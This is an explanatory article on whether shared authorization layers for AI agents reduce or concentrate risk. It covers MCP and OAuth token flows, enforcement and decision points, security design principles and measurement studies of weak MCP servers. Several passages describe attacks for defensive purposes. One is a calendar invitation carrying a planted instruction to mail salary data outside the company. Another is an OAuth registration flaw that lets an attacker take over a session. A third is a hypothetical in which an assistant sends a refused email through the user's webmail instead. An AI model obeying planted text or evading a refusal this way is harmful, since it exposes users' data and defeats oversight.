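# Shared authorization infrastructure for AI agents: does it reduce safety risk or concentrate it?

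## What an authorization layer does and what applications can share

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as email, databases and payment systems. Each request by an agent to read, change or send something outside the model is a tool call. Each tool call needs authorization, which is a decision about whether an identified party may take a given action. Developers can write and maintain these checks in each application, or many applications can depend on the same rules, code or services, called a shared authorization layer.

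Both arrangements are much older than agents, but agents make the choice between them harder to postpone. A conventional program makes the calls its programmers wrote, while an agent decides which calls to make as it runs, based on a goal in ordinary language and whatever it reads along the way. The number of tools agents can call is also growing fast. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026, all in public repositories for a single protocol.

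### One tool call from start to finish

An employee asks an office assistant, an AI agent, to send the reviewed quarterly report to Alice, a contact at a partner firm. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) analyzes a similar task, and its terms apply here. The employee's *authority* is everything she may read or do. The *grant* is the part of that authority she gives the assistant for this task, under stated conditions. A *permission* is a single allowed operation, such as reading one folder. An *approval* is a person's explicit confirmation, here the reviewer's sign-off that the report may leave the company.

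Handing over the grant is called delegation. In impersonation, by contrast, the agent uses the employee's own login, so the mail system cannot distinguish the agent from the employee. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, argues that agents should stop impersonating users and instead show their own identity and proof of whom they act for. The assistant may also delegate in turn. If it passes the draft to a second agent for proofreading, that agent needs permission to read the draft but not to send mail.

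Before any system can decide about the report, it has to authenticate whoever is asking, which means verifying their identity. Here that happens twice: the employee logs in, and the assistant's software proves which program it is. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, distinguishes authentication from authorization, which means granting access. In one of its examples, two airline agents have both logged in correctly but have different permissions. The reservation agent may make and cancel bookings, but only the agent who boards the flight may print the full passenger list.

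The grant then has to travel from the employee to the email tool, and it travels as a token, a digital credential that states what its holder may do and until when. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used protocol that connects agents to tools and data. Its rules for tokens, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), build on OAuth 2.1, a general scheme by which a person gives one program limited access to another. For the report, the procedure runs like this:

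1. The assistant contacts the server that offers the email tool, without a token. The server refuses and points to the authorization server that issues tokens for it.
2. The assistant opens the employee's browser at that authorization server, where she agrees to the requested access.
3. The authorization server returns a short code, and the assistant exchanges it for a token. Both requests name the email tool's server, and that server must reject any token that the authorization server issued for a different one.
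4. The assistant attaches the token to every later request. If the token turns out to be too narrow for some operation, the server replies with the missing permissions and the assistant can go back for a broader one.

The model has now read the records, written the report and received the reviewer's sign-off. It produces a structured call that names the tool, the recipient and the attachment. Surapani and colleagues argue that this output is only a proposal. A model can misread its instructions or follow someone else's, so its decision to call a tool cannot count as permission to do so.

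Two components control whether the call goes through. The enforcement point intercepts the call, the decision point applies the rules and returns "permit" or "deny", and the enforcement point then lets the call through or blocks it. The enforcement point must be in the path of the call, either inside the email tool's server or in a gateway between agents and several such servers. The decision point can be anywhere the enforcement point can reach, and one decision point can serve hundreds of enforcement points. A company can therefore leave enforcement next to each tool and keep all its decisions in one place.

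A question in a fixed form passes between the two components. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026), a draft from the OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group, sets out how to build this question from a tool call. The *subject* is the employee, whose identifier the enforcement point reads from the token. The *action* is the name of the tool, unless the tool's developer declares something more specific. The *resource* comes from the arguments of the call, so for the report it could be a message to Alice's address. The *context* holds anything else the rules may need, such as the identity of the assistant and the reference number of the review. One call can produce several questions. In one of the draft's examples, a tool that copies a file needs permission to read at the source and write at the destination.

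OAuth alone cannot settle whether this agent, for this user, may call this tool with these arguments (Olivier, 2026). Its permissions, called scopes, are labels such as "may send mail". Olivier also describes a rule in the AuthZEN interface that a refusal is never returned as a technical error, and a malformed request is never returned as a refusal. An enforcement point can therefore distinguish "the rules forbid this" from "there is no answer". The distinction matters when something breaks, because without an answer the enforcement point must either block the action (fail closed) or allow it (fail open).

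If the reviewer has not signed off yet, a flat "deny" would mislead the assistant, since the rules would allow the same message an hour later. In 2026, the OpenID Foundation approved a separate working draft for such cases. It lets an application request the missing approval, track it and ask for a decision again.

If the answer is "permit", the enforcement point forwards the call. The email tool's server then usually has to log in to the company's mail platform. MCP forbids it to pass along the token it received from the assistant, so it needs a separate credential. South observed in October 2025 that MCP had not fully standardized this step and that developers often relied on custom solutions.

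Until the message leaves, the employee or the company can still revoke the grant, withdrawing the authority already given. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted, and that only the service carrying out the request can stop it. Once Alice has received the report, no one can recall it.

### Where the check sits

Every component in this chain can work correctly while the report still goes to the wrong person. In Zhou and Zhang's version of the story, the user's grant covers one summary and one recipient, and the written policy records both. The system then issues a credential that carries only a general right to send mail. The mail service validates the credential, which is genuine, and has no basis for delivering to Alice and refusing Bob. Zhou and Zhang state what should have held as a condition:

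α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and E gives the effects those controls allow. The function α translates those effects back into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. The controls allow delivery to Bob, but the policy does not, so the condition fails even though no check has malfunctioned.

Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings. One invitation contains a planted sentence asking for the user's salary information to be sent to an outside address. The model treats the sentence as an instruction and proposes two calls, one to the personnel system and one to the mail system. The enforcement point denies both because the user granted only read access to one week of the calendar. It does not have to recognize the planted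 text as malicious to do this.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish six places for an enforcement point, and the same email can pass at one and fail at another.

| Position of the check | What it can examine | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the model | The tool's name and the arguments of the call | Calls that another agent makes by a different route |
| In the program that coordinates the agent's steps | The task, earlier steps and delegated work | Anything outside that one framework |
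| In a wrapper around the tool | The arguments, including the recipient | Hidden side effects of the tool; the origin of an address |
| At a gateway or the tool's server | The token, the operation and its target | The user's original task; the influence of planted text |
| At the operating system | Files, network connections and processes | An email or transfer with valid form and a wrong purpose |
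| In the service that holds the data | The final operation | The people and agents behind the credential |

Moving a check from the model toward the data increases its power to stop calls, until it can block nearly any call, but reduces the information available to it about the task. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a sound system needs checks at several of these places. A gateway and the services behind it are the natural places for a check that many applications share, because calls from all of them converge there. Both are close to the data, however, so a shared check there has little information about why a call is being made.

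### Six things that applications can share

The assistant's single call relied on a published protocol, rules someone had written, a program that applied them, a running server, stored secrets and the people who ran all of it. Applications can share any of these without sharing the others. The kind of failure that would harm every user depends on which of them is shared.

**A standard** is a published description of how components exchange requests and replies. Examples include OAuth 2.1 as MCP uses it and the AuthZEN interface between enforcement points and decision points, which is one of several proposals in this area. Members approved the AuthZEN interface by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026). A standard could harm all its users only if its text contained a flaw that persisted in faithful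 implementations. Products that share a standard can also differ in how they authorize requests. OAuth 2.1 was still a draft in August 2026, as Surapani and colleagues record, and MCP makes authorization optional, so one product that supports MCP may check tokens carefully while another has no check at all.

The decision point applies **a set of rules**, which applications can share. A company might write one rule about which outsiders may receive financial reports and use it for both its web applications and its agents. Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026) describe this arrangement in *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, with a single policy engine behind ordinary web interfaces and agent tools. Their drafts also contain default mappings, which are fixed translations of each kind of MCP request into a question for the decision point. Anyone who adopts the drafts can share these mappings. A mistake in a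 shared rule or mapping would affect every application that uses it. If the rule counts every address at the partner firm as an approved recipient, each application that loads it will send reports to the wrong people there, even though all the software works as designed.

**Program code** can be common to otherwise unconnected firms. Open Policy Agent, for example, is an open-source policy engine that organizations can download and run as their decision point. A bug in a released version would harm all of that version's users only if something triggered it in each separate copy. Users of a different version or engine may escape it. Standards partly determine how easily a firm can switch engines. Curity's *OpenID Authorization Exchange (AuthZEN)*, a page by a vendor of identity software, points out that an enforcement point written for Open Policy Agent will not work with an engine built for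 XACML, an older policy framework, and presents a common interface as the solution.

**A running service** is a live system that applications consult while they work, such as a company's identity provider. The provider supports single sign-on, which lets employees log in once for many applications. Such a service can also handle agents. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) describes an MCP extension from June 2026 that lets a company's identity provider grant access to the servers the company has approved. MCP itself does not require a shared service, since the authorization server may be part of the tool's own server or a separate entity. An outage or break-in at the provider would affect every application that depends on it, even if the standard, the rules and the code had no flaws.

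**Stored credentials and signing keys** are secrets whose theft would hurt everyone who relies on them. A token vault keeps the credentials for mail, files and payments so that agents never hold them. Zhou and Zhang describe a research design of this type, SUDP, in which a custodian holds the secrets, compares the user's approval with a standardized description of the operation and then carries out the matching operation itself. Issuers use signing keys to make their tokens or identity documents verifiable. SPIFFE and its companion software SPIRE, for instance, give programs short-lived identity documents, and programs that accept those documents depend on the issuer's keys. Unlike an outage, theft can leave a vault running normally while an attacker holds a copy of its contents, and restarting the service would not help until someone replaced the secrets.

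**An operator** is the organization that runs the authorization infrastructure. According to Surapani and colleagues, each agent on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud platform for building agents, works under a role in Amazon's permission system. Every call passes through that system, and Amazon also manages the audit logs. Operators are listed separately because one operator can run thousands of technically separate services. A mistaken change across those services, a hijacked administrator's account or a decision to withdraw the product could affect all the operator's customers.

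These six often come bundled. A company that rents an identity provider from a cloud vendor gets the operator, the running service, the keys and the code in one purchase, usually with some default rules. They can also be split between teams in a single company. In the arrangement Tulshibagwale and Olivier propose in their July announcement, a tool's developers declare how its arguments map to an authorization question, while a central IT team runs the gateway that enforces the answer.

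### Two firms, the same software, separate servers

The distinction is harder to apply when two firms both follow OAuth 2.1 through MCP and run the same version of the same open-source decision point, but each has its own servers, writes its own rules and manages its own keys. It is unclear whether they share an authorization layer.

In daily operation, an outage of one firm's authorization server does not stop agents at a second firm that runs its own, and a badly written rule at the first firm does no harm at the second. Stolen credentials should not carry over either. Under the current revision of the protocol, a program that connects to several authorization servers must record which server issued each set of client credentials, never use them with another server, and register again if the authorization server changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Tools must also reject tokens meant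 for other tools. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes these refinements as making trust relationships explicit, so that a credential from one setting is less likely to be accepted in another. Tabata adds that none of these ideas is new, but that they matter more for agents because one agent may deal with many servers across company borders.

A bug in the common code, however, affects both firms. If the decision point misreads recipient addresses that contain an unusual character and returns "permit" for all of them, both firms have had this hole since they installed the software. Engineers call the result a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a cause. The two firms don't share a single point of failure, which is a component whose failure makes everything that depends on it fail. An attacker therefore has to find and reach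 each firm's server, the firms can repair the fault on different days, and an alarm at one can warn the other. This advantage may be brief, because an attacker who has worked out the exploit can try it on both firms within minutes.

So the two firms share the risks of a standard and a body of code, but not those of a service, a vault or an operator. Small details of the set-up can add other shared risks, most of which a diagram of who runs which server will miss. If both firms leave the software's default rules in place, they share rules too. If both accept automatic updates, the maintainer of the code can alter both decision points overnight and starts to resemble an operator. If both rent their servers from the same cloud vendor, they do share an operator. And if both hire the same vendor's assistant, that vendor may hold credentials for each of them in one store. The protocol's rule stops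 honest software from using a credential at the wrong server, but it doesn't stop a thief who copies the store.

### Complete mediation and least common mechanism

When Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975, testers regularly broke into general-purpose systems, and no method existed for building a large system without flaws. They instead offered eight design principles drawn from experience. Designers of agent systems have returned to these principles. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) proposes a framework that applies them to how agents communicate, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) includes complete mediation and least privilege among its basic rules for defending agents.

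Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. For an agent, that is every tool call, including calls made during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder added that the system needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Complete mediation is harder to achieve for agents because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, one action can set off effects in several tools, in other agents and in outside services, so a check on the first call alone may miss most of what follows.

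Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple. Users complain when a program wrongly refuses them access, but ordinary use does not reveal when it wrongly allows access, because ordinary users do not try to do things they shouldn't be able to do. Someone has to find such errors by reading the code line by line, which is only feasible when there is little code. Together, the two principles favour one small check that every tool call passes through and that experts have examined closely. If forty applications each have their own checks, a reviewer has forty programs to read, and a single forgotten check leaves some calls unchecked.

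Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism, by contrast, is to minimize the mechanisms that several users share and all depend on. Any shared mechanism could leak information from one user to another. It also has to satisfy every user that it is safe, which is harder than satisfying one or a few. For example, a designer could build a new function into the supervisor, the central program that all users share, or offer it as a library routine that each user can treat as his own. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred the library because a user who distrusts the routine can replace it or do without it, and so avoid harm from a mistake in it. In today's terms, they preferred shared code to a shared running service. A company does the reverse when it moves authorization out of its applications and into a central server.

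The remaining five principles mostly concern how much damage a mistake can do. Fail-safe defaults refuse access unless it has been granted, so an error tends to block something and people notice it quickly. Least privilege gives each program only the authority its job requires. Separation of privilege requires two keys held by different people, so that no single accident or betrayal is enough to gain access. Open design means that protection must not depend on keeping the mechanism secret, and psychological acceptability means that controls should be easy for people to use correctly and routinely. Saltzer and Schroeder did not regard any of the eight principles as absolute. They treated a violation as a warning to review the design carefully and make sure that someone has dealt with the trouble or that it does not matter.

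A shared authorization layer for AI agents deliberately violates the principle of least common mechanism for the sake of complete mediation and economy of mechanism. Whether it reduces risk or concentrates it depends on how many missing or faulty checks it would fix in separate applications, and on how much harm follows when the layer itself is wrong, unavailable or controlled by an attacker. Neither quantity has a single value for all shared authorization, because a flawed standard, a bad rule, an identity provider outage and a stolen signing key affect different numbers of agents, at different speeds, and leave users with different ways to avoid the harm.

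## The argument that common checks are safer than separate ones

The argument for a shared authorization layer has four premises:

1. Teams that write their own authorization often get it wrong.
2. A common layer will be better built and better tested than the checks it replaces.
3. Applications will send their agents' actions through it.
4. A company can then change rules, revoke access and audit actions once for all its applications.

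The argument depends on all four premises being true. If separate checks already worked well, a common check would improve little, and even a flawless common check cannot stop calls that bypass it. So far, researchers have found much better evidence that separate checks fail than that agents' actions will pass through a common one.

### Three papers in favor of common infrastructure

The OpenID Foundation's white paper of October 2025 makes the argument most directly. In it, South advises services that offer tools to agents to leave authentication and authorization decisions to a dedicated authorization server or identity provider instead of writing their own logic. Application developers can then concentrate on their product while a security team manages the rules. South also warns against vendors each building a proprietary identity system for agents, because developers would have to integrate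 with each system separately, and each would have its own security model and weaknesses.

However, South says the advice works best inside a single organization, where everyone already trusts the same identity provider. Existing methods may fall short when agents work across companies, run for long periods without a user present, or serve several people at once. WorkOS, a company that sells sign-on software, supported the lead author's time on the paper.

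Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) make a broader case in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They define agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how agents affect the world. They compare training an agent to behave well to teaching people to drive, and infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras. Their proposals include identifiers for individual agents, links between an agent and a legally responsible person, and "oversight layers" that let someone review or reject an agent's action.

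Much of this supports putting controls outside the model, which each application could do for itself. Chan and colleagues note that an oversight layer is useful even if few others adopt one, but an agent's identifier is useful only if other parties can recognize it. Their case for sharing is therefore stronger for identifiers and protocols than for the check itself.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. Participants ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance, behind a national deterrence strategy for AI and better sharing of information about incidents. The agenda, published in July, proposes open standards and shared infrastructure for agent permissions, including reference implementations and audit records that different organizations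 can read. It gives two main reasons. Existing systems assume people with stable roles and fairly predictable habits, while an agent may be short-lived and work across several organizations. People would also spend so much time approving agents' requests that many would stop reading them. (Using a second agent as the reviewer is a weak remedy, because similar models tend to make similar mistakes.)

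Some of the agenda's contributors disclose that they stand to gain from its advice. Gekker, Lahav and Nevo work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI laboratories and governments, and Lahav and Nevo hold equity in it. Smith co-founded Watertight AI, a startup that develops tools for monitoring agents, and the disclosure lists permission frameworks among the recommendations that could expand the company's market. RAND, the research organization where several other contributors work, gave the draft to reviewers with no financial interest in the outcome and showed them the disclosure first. The ranking is still expert opinion and does not measure how much harm a permission framework would prevent.

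The three papers also recommend different kinds of sharing. South wants a running service inside each company. Gekker and colleagues want common standards and code, but leave open whether agents should carry tokens that prove their permissions or a central service should verify each request. Chan and colleagues focus mostly on protocols that work between organizations. None proposes a single authorization service for the whole industry.

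### How often separate checks fail

*The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), from the software security nonprofit OWASP, ranks broken access control first, as the previous edition did. Broken access control is the usual name for failures of authorization. Security firms and other contributors supplied test data on more than 2.8 million applications. On average, 3.73% of the applications tested had at least one of the 40 weaknesses in the category.

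That rate is lower than "often get it wrong" suggests, but it probably understates the problem, because OWASP says its data largely reflect what the industry can test for automatically. A scanner can detect a page that opens without a login, but it is much harder for it to detect that a sales clerk can read the payroll and shouldn't, because that depends on the company's own rules.

The figure also describes ordinary web applications. For agents, the best evidence comes from studies of MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used two search engines that index internet-connected machines to find 28,715 candidates, then kept the 7,973 that correctly answered an MCP greeting. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 29% relied on a fixed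 token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth.

Most of the open servers in the team's random sample were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a customer database that a company had meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 servers that did use OAuth and confirmed 325 flaws, with at least one on every server. The most common, on 114 servers, involved dynamic client registration, which lets a program sign itself up with an authorization server without a person's help. When it registers, the program gives an address where the server should send a short code, which the program later exchanges for a token. These servers accepted any address from anyone. An attacker can therefore register their own address and send an employee a link to the genuine authorization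 page. If the employee agrees, the server sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and takes over the employee's session.

A second safeguard, called PKCE, is meant to make a stolen code useless. The program creates a one-time secret, sends a scrambled version of it at the start, and must produce the original when it exchanges the code. On 81 of the 119 servers, an attacker could skip this step or switch it to an unsafe form.

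The result of 119 out of 119 comes from a sample that leans toward weak servers. The team selected only servers that advertised dynamic registration, fewer than half of those using OAuth, which helps explain why registration flaws dominate. It also had to leave out 316 servers because strict company access controls blocked the tests, and those were the servers most likely to have had a security team behind them.

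For the independent study *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) gathered addresses from eleven sources in July 2026, confirmed 640 MCP servers and actively tested 414. Of the tested servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth, though some of these may have used keys. In Zhou and colleagues' sample, about 58% of the servers without OAuth had no authentication. If Padilla's servers divided the same way, a little over half of those tested would have been fully open. Padilla also counted 687 tools that could run commands on the server's computer with no access controls, and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. Several of these were ordinary programming errors, such as letting a database execute text from a request as a command. An authorization layer would limit who could exploit such errors but would not remove them.

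Zhou and colleagues looked for missing or faulty authentication, while Padilla tested for a wider range of vulnerabilities. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, examined whether servers check the right caller. In 6,137 MCP servers, they traced the code from incoming tool calls to sensitive operations, looking for a check that tied permission to the caller. Where the code left this unclear, they ran the server. In 46.4% of cases, the authorization was missing, or the server stored it after the first use and applied it to later calls.

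Stored authorization is easy to overlook because the first user sees a normal login. An employee's assistant connects to a server, the employee approves access to a company account, and the server stores the approval. Another agent that can reach the server then calls the same tool. The server does not check who is calling, so the second agent uses the employee's approval without stealing anything.

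Huang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the lack of a common layer. Android enforces camera and microphone permissions the same way for every app, even a badly written one. MCP has no equivalent layer and no standard development kit with authorization built in, so each server's developers define and enforce their own permissions.

Together, the studies support the first premise for publicly visible MCP servers. They provide less evidence about systems inside companies, which outsiders cannot scan, and they count a hobby project and a bank's server equally. They also combine faulty checks with missing ones, which need different remedies. A common layer could replace a faulty check, but a developer who never added a check may not connect to a common layer either. Padilla points out that the popular hosting platforms for these servers do not themselves require authentication. A safer default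 on those platforms would reach developers who never think about authentication.

### Whether a common layer would be better built

Economy of mechanism is one reason to expect shared checks to be of better quality. If 40 application teams can each spend two weeks reviewing their own authorization code, spending the same 80 weeks on one shared component would allow a thorough review and leave time for repairs.

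One team can also keep up with changing rules more easily than 40 can. MCP's first version, in November 2024, did not require authentication. The March 2025 revision added OAuth 2.1, the June revision tightened the rules about which server a token is for, and the November revision introduced a preferred replacement for dynamic registration. Zhou and colleagues suspect that many developers did only what was needed to make connections work and left security checks incomplete.

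Authentication failures rank seventh on OWASP's list of web application security risks, and OWASP says the growing use of standardized authentication frameworks appears to have made them less common, although it gives no figure for the improvement. Most developers no longer build their own login systems, while each application usually still handles its own authorization. The comparison offers some evidence for common components, but authentication is also easier to standardize than authorization, since proving who someone is works much the same way in a hospital as in a bank.

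*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) provides a more direct test by evaluating a shared proxy between agents and their MCP tools. The proxy hides any tool that an agent may not use and checks permission again when a call arrives. Giving the model a list of permitted tools and telling it to use no others did not reliably keep it to the list. With the proxy in place, the experiment's measure of unauthorized tool use fell to 0%. This is good evidence for enforcing permissions outside the model, but weaker evidence for sharing the check, because the experiment compared the proxy with written instructions and not with a competent check in each application. The result also assumes that the token issuer is trustworthy and the list of tools is uncorrupted, so it leaves out the failures that would do the most damage to a shared layer.

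There is also evidence that common components can be mediocre. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers chose dynamic registration because it was convenient and came ready-made in OAuth software. If so, many of the unsafe servers did use shared code, which made the risky option easier to choose. They also cite a 2022 test by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. These providers were dedicated login services, the kind of specialist a common layer would rely on.

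The ready-made frameworks that developers use to build agents have a similar gap. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three of them. All three controlled which tools an agent could see, but none checked the arguments of each call by default. With those default settings, an office assistant allowed to send mail could send the quarterly report to anyone.

Whether a provider does better than this depends partly on what it gains from security, and providers of authorization software have some strong reasons to invest in it. A provider can spread the cost of specialists over all its customers, a single repair protects them all, and it could lose much of its business after a publicized break-in. Large customers can also demand audits before they sign.

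Other incentives work against investment. Most customers can't judge the quality of a security product, but they notice at once if it is slow to set up or blocks legitimate work. Customers and the people whose data they hold bear much of the loss from a break-in. Customers who have connected dozens of applications to one provider will also find it expensive to leave, so the provider has less reason to fear losing them.

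Outside certification does not necessarily solve this. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which sold privacy seals to websites and often failed to carry out the checks it advertised. One study they cite found that websites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. They also doubt that the market will supply enough oversight of agents. Social media companies have declined to offer some controls users want, possibly because those controls would reduce advertising revenue. An AI company might likewise hesitate to let users restrict purchases that earn it money. These analogies concern oversight more than authorization software, but they show why a provider's size and expertise do not guarantee a careful product.

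The technical job is also harder than the Android comparison implies. A phone has a short list of sensitive resources, but agent tools can run programs, change customer records, move a mouse pointer or send money. Huang and colleagues conclude that no single permission interface can govern these tools uniformly. A common layer can work well for tasks that are the same everywhere, such as validating tokens, identifying callers and recording decisions. Rules about particular operations still need someone who knows the application, and a company that moves those rules to a central team may lose that knowledge.

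### Which actions would reach the common layer

Surapani and colleagues argue that the system should decide whether to authorize each tool call, because a broad credential issued at the start of a session lets later actions go unchecked. A common layer can do this only for agents that the company knows about and can tell apart.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as independent identities and that 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed passwords for software. Other agents borrow a person's credentials. The paper takes both percentages from another publication, so they are best read as a rough sign of how common these practices are.

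A shared key causes trouble even when calls pass through a common layer. If five agents use one key, the decision point cannot tell them apart. It must give each agent every permission that any of the five needs, and its records will not show which agent did what.

Otsuka and colleagues also cite an analysis of 27 million software identities in companies, which found 144 software identities for every human one. Company sign-on systems were built around employees, whom the personnel department adds when they arrive and removes when they leave, but nobody has to tell that department about a new agent. Tools also appear and disappear quickly. Of the 464 MCP servers that Padilla confirmed in one round of measurements, 41.6% were gone by the next round, about three days later. A central team that reviews each new server before connecting it would struggle to keep up, and developers in a hurry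 would have a reason to bypass it.

Some routes avoid a common layer by design. Many MCP servers run on the user's computer, where the assistant starts them as local programs. Padilla notes that these programs run under the user's identity and can use the user's files. Their messages never cross the company network, so a gateway there will not detect an assistant deleting a folder on an employee's laptop.

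Agents that operate a web browser are even harder to check. They click the same buttons as a person, in a session where the person has already logged in, and South says they bypass all the authorization controls built for software interfaces. The website has great difficulty telling the agent's clicks from the user's. If the email tool's server refuses an office assistant's request to send the report, the assistant might open the employee's webmail and send it from there. Alice would then receive the report even though the common layer had accurately recorded a refusal.

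To close these gaps, companies can configure their own tools to refuse any call that doesn't come through the gateway and stop staff from installing unapproved agents. Chan and colleagues suggest making the approved route more attractive by giving agents separate channels with simpler interfaces and higher usage limits. This incentive weakens as agents get better at using pages designed for people, which they still struggled with in 2025. Chan and colleagues also warn that monitoring such channels would miss incidents if few agents used them.

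Coverage is therefore the weakest of the four premises. A company can achieve it for tools it owns and agents it runs, a setting close to the one South recommends, but no one can require it on the open internet.

### Changing rules and auditing actions once

A common layer has its clearest advantage when a rule changes. If a company decides that no agent may send financial reports outside the firm, a central team can change one rule, and every application that consults the decision point will apply it to the next request. With separate checks, each team has to find and change the right code in its own application, then test and release it. Until the last team finishes, some applications still follow the old rule.

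This advantage applies to shared rules and running services, but a shared standard can be harder to change than separate ones, since each user has to switch and gains little by switching first. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other where to send internet traffic. Any network can announce a route, and the basic protocol can't verify it. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within Pakistan and accidentally took it down worldwide. Networks have since been slow to adopt a version that can verify routes.

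Auditing also gets easier when requests pass through one place. South observes that systems now often log an agent's action as if the user had performed it. If the token names both the employee and the agent, the enforcement point can record both in the same format for every application. An investigator can then list everything one agent did across the company without reconciling 40 sets of logs.

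Chan and colleagues point out that an ordinary OAuth token belongs to one service, so by itself it cannot link an agent's activity at one company to its activity at another, or a sub-agent to the agent that created it. Surapani and colleagues set a higher standard, under which people can trace each consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

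### Revoking one agent in 40 applications

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker takes control of one agent that can act in 40 of a company's applications, and that an administrator needs 15 minutes to cancel its access in one place. With separate checks, the administrator works through the applications one by one, so the first stays open to the attacker for 15 minutes, the second for 30, and the last for 10 hours. The times for all 40 add up to 205 application-hours of access.

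| Arrangement | Cancellations needed | Time until the last access ends | Total access left to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks in all 40 applications | 40 | 10 hours | 205 application-hours |
| Common server issues one-hour tokens, which applications accept until they expire | 1 | Up to 1 hour 15 minutes | About 30 application-hours |
| Applications ask a common decision point about every call | 1 | 15 minutes | 10 application-hours |
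| The same decision point covers 32 applications, and 8 have their own checks | 9 | 2 hours 15 minutes | 19 application-hours |

The second row assumes that the tokens have half an hour left on average when the administrator cancels the agent's access. An application that verifies tokens without contacting the issuer saves time on each call, but it keeps accepting a revoked token until the token expires. An agent that makes one call per second could make 3,600 calls in the last hour before its token expires. Gekker and colleagues suggest that agents can tolerate more frequent checks than conventional programs, because their tasks take longer and a short delay for each check matters less.

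Extra staff would remove much of the difference in speed. Ten administrators working in parallel could cancel all 40 separate permissions in an hour and leave the attacker about 25 application-hours, slightly less than with one-hour tokens. But they would still have to find every place where the agent had access. If they had a 98% chance of handling each application correctly, and mistakes were independent, the chance of closing all 40 would be 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, so the attacker would probably keep access somewhere. A common layer replaces the 40 chances of a mistake with one, provided its list of applications is complete.

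Shared keys undo much of this benefit. If the compromised agent uses the same key as four others, the administrator cannot stop it without stopping them too, and may hesitate to do that during a working day. Gekker and colleagues recommend giving each agent a short-lived identity with permissions for one task. This lets the administrator revoke one agent alone and limits what an attacker gains by compromising it.

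Revocation is harder when agents delegate, and South calls it "largely unsolved" in such systems. Some newer tokens let an agent make a copy with narrower permissions for a sub-agent without contacting the issuer, so the common server may have no record of the copy. When the administrator revokes the first agent's access, there is no clear way to immediately notify sub-agents further down the chain, some of which may belong to other companies.

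South describes several standards that could help. The Shared Signals Framework lets one system notify others of security events in near real time, and OpenID Provider Commands let an identity provider tell an application to end a particular account's access. After the emergency, a company should also delete the agent's identity, since canceling its current credentials may leave a registration that an attacker can reuse. These measures work only in applications that support the standards and act on the messages.

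Because a revocation may arrive late, South also suggests credentials that expire after a fixed number of operations. If the compromised agent's credential for each of the 40 applications allowed 20 operations, and no one renewed the credentials, the attacker could perform at most 800 operations, however long the administrator took to revoke access. A company can also set such limits in separate applications, so this protection does not require a common layer.

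## What a shared layer can check and what it misses

When a decision point returns "permit", the rules allow the action, but it may still be unsafe in the sense that the person who set the task would not accept the result. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) treats these as two different questions. Whether an action follows the rules has a yes-or-no answer that anyone can confirm later from the records, for instance by checking that a purchase stayed within its budget. Software can only estimate whether the action did what the user wanted. Nobody can confirm this afterwards, because nobody can observe what the user had in mind, and a user who accepts a result may only be putting up with it.

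Better rules make the permitted actions match the safe ones more closely, but only if the component that applies the rules has the facts they depend on. A shared layer has some of those facts, the application has others, and some are in neither.

### Three permitted actions that do harm

Suppose the office assistant is allowed to email Alice at the partner firm, and it attaches a confidential merger plan instead of the quarterly report. A shared layer that receives only the employee's name, the mail tool and Alice's address has no basis for blocking the email. The document store, however, labels the plan as confidential. If the store sends this label with the file, and the enforcement point includes it in the authorization request, one shared rule can block such messages from every application.

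The assistant might instead read the plan and summarize it in the email body. The label stays in the store, and neither the mail application nor the common layer can distinguish the summary from ordinary text. Surapani and colleagues point out that a call to a mail tool can pass every check on the form of its arguments while its body contains customer data from another task. Catching this requires information-flow control, which tracks the sources that influenced each piece of text the model writes. The strongest evidence they found for it in agents came from tested prototypes, not systems in everyday use.

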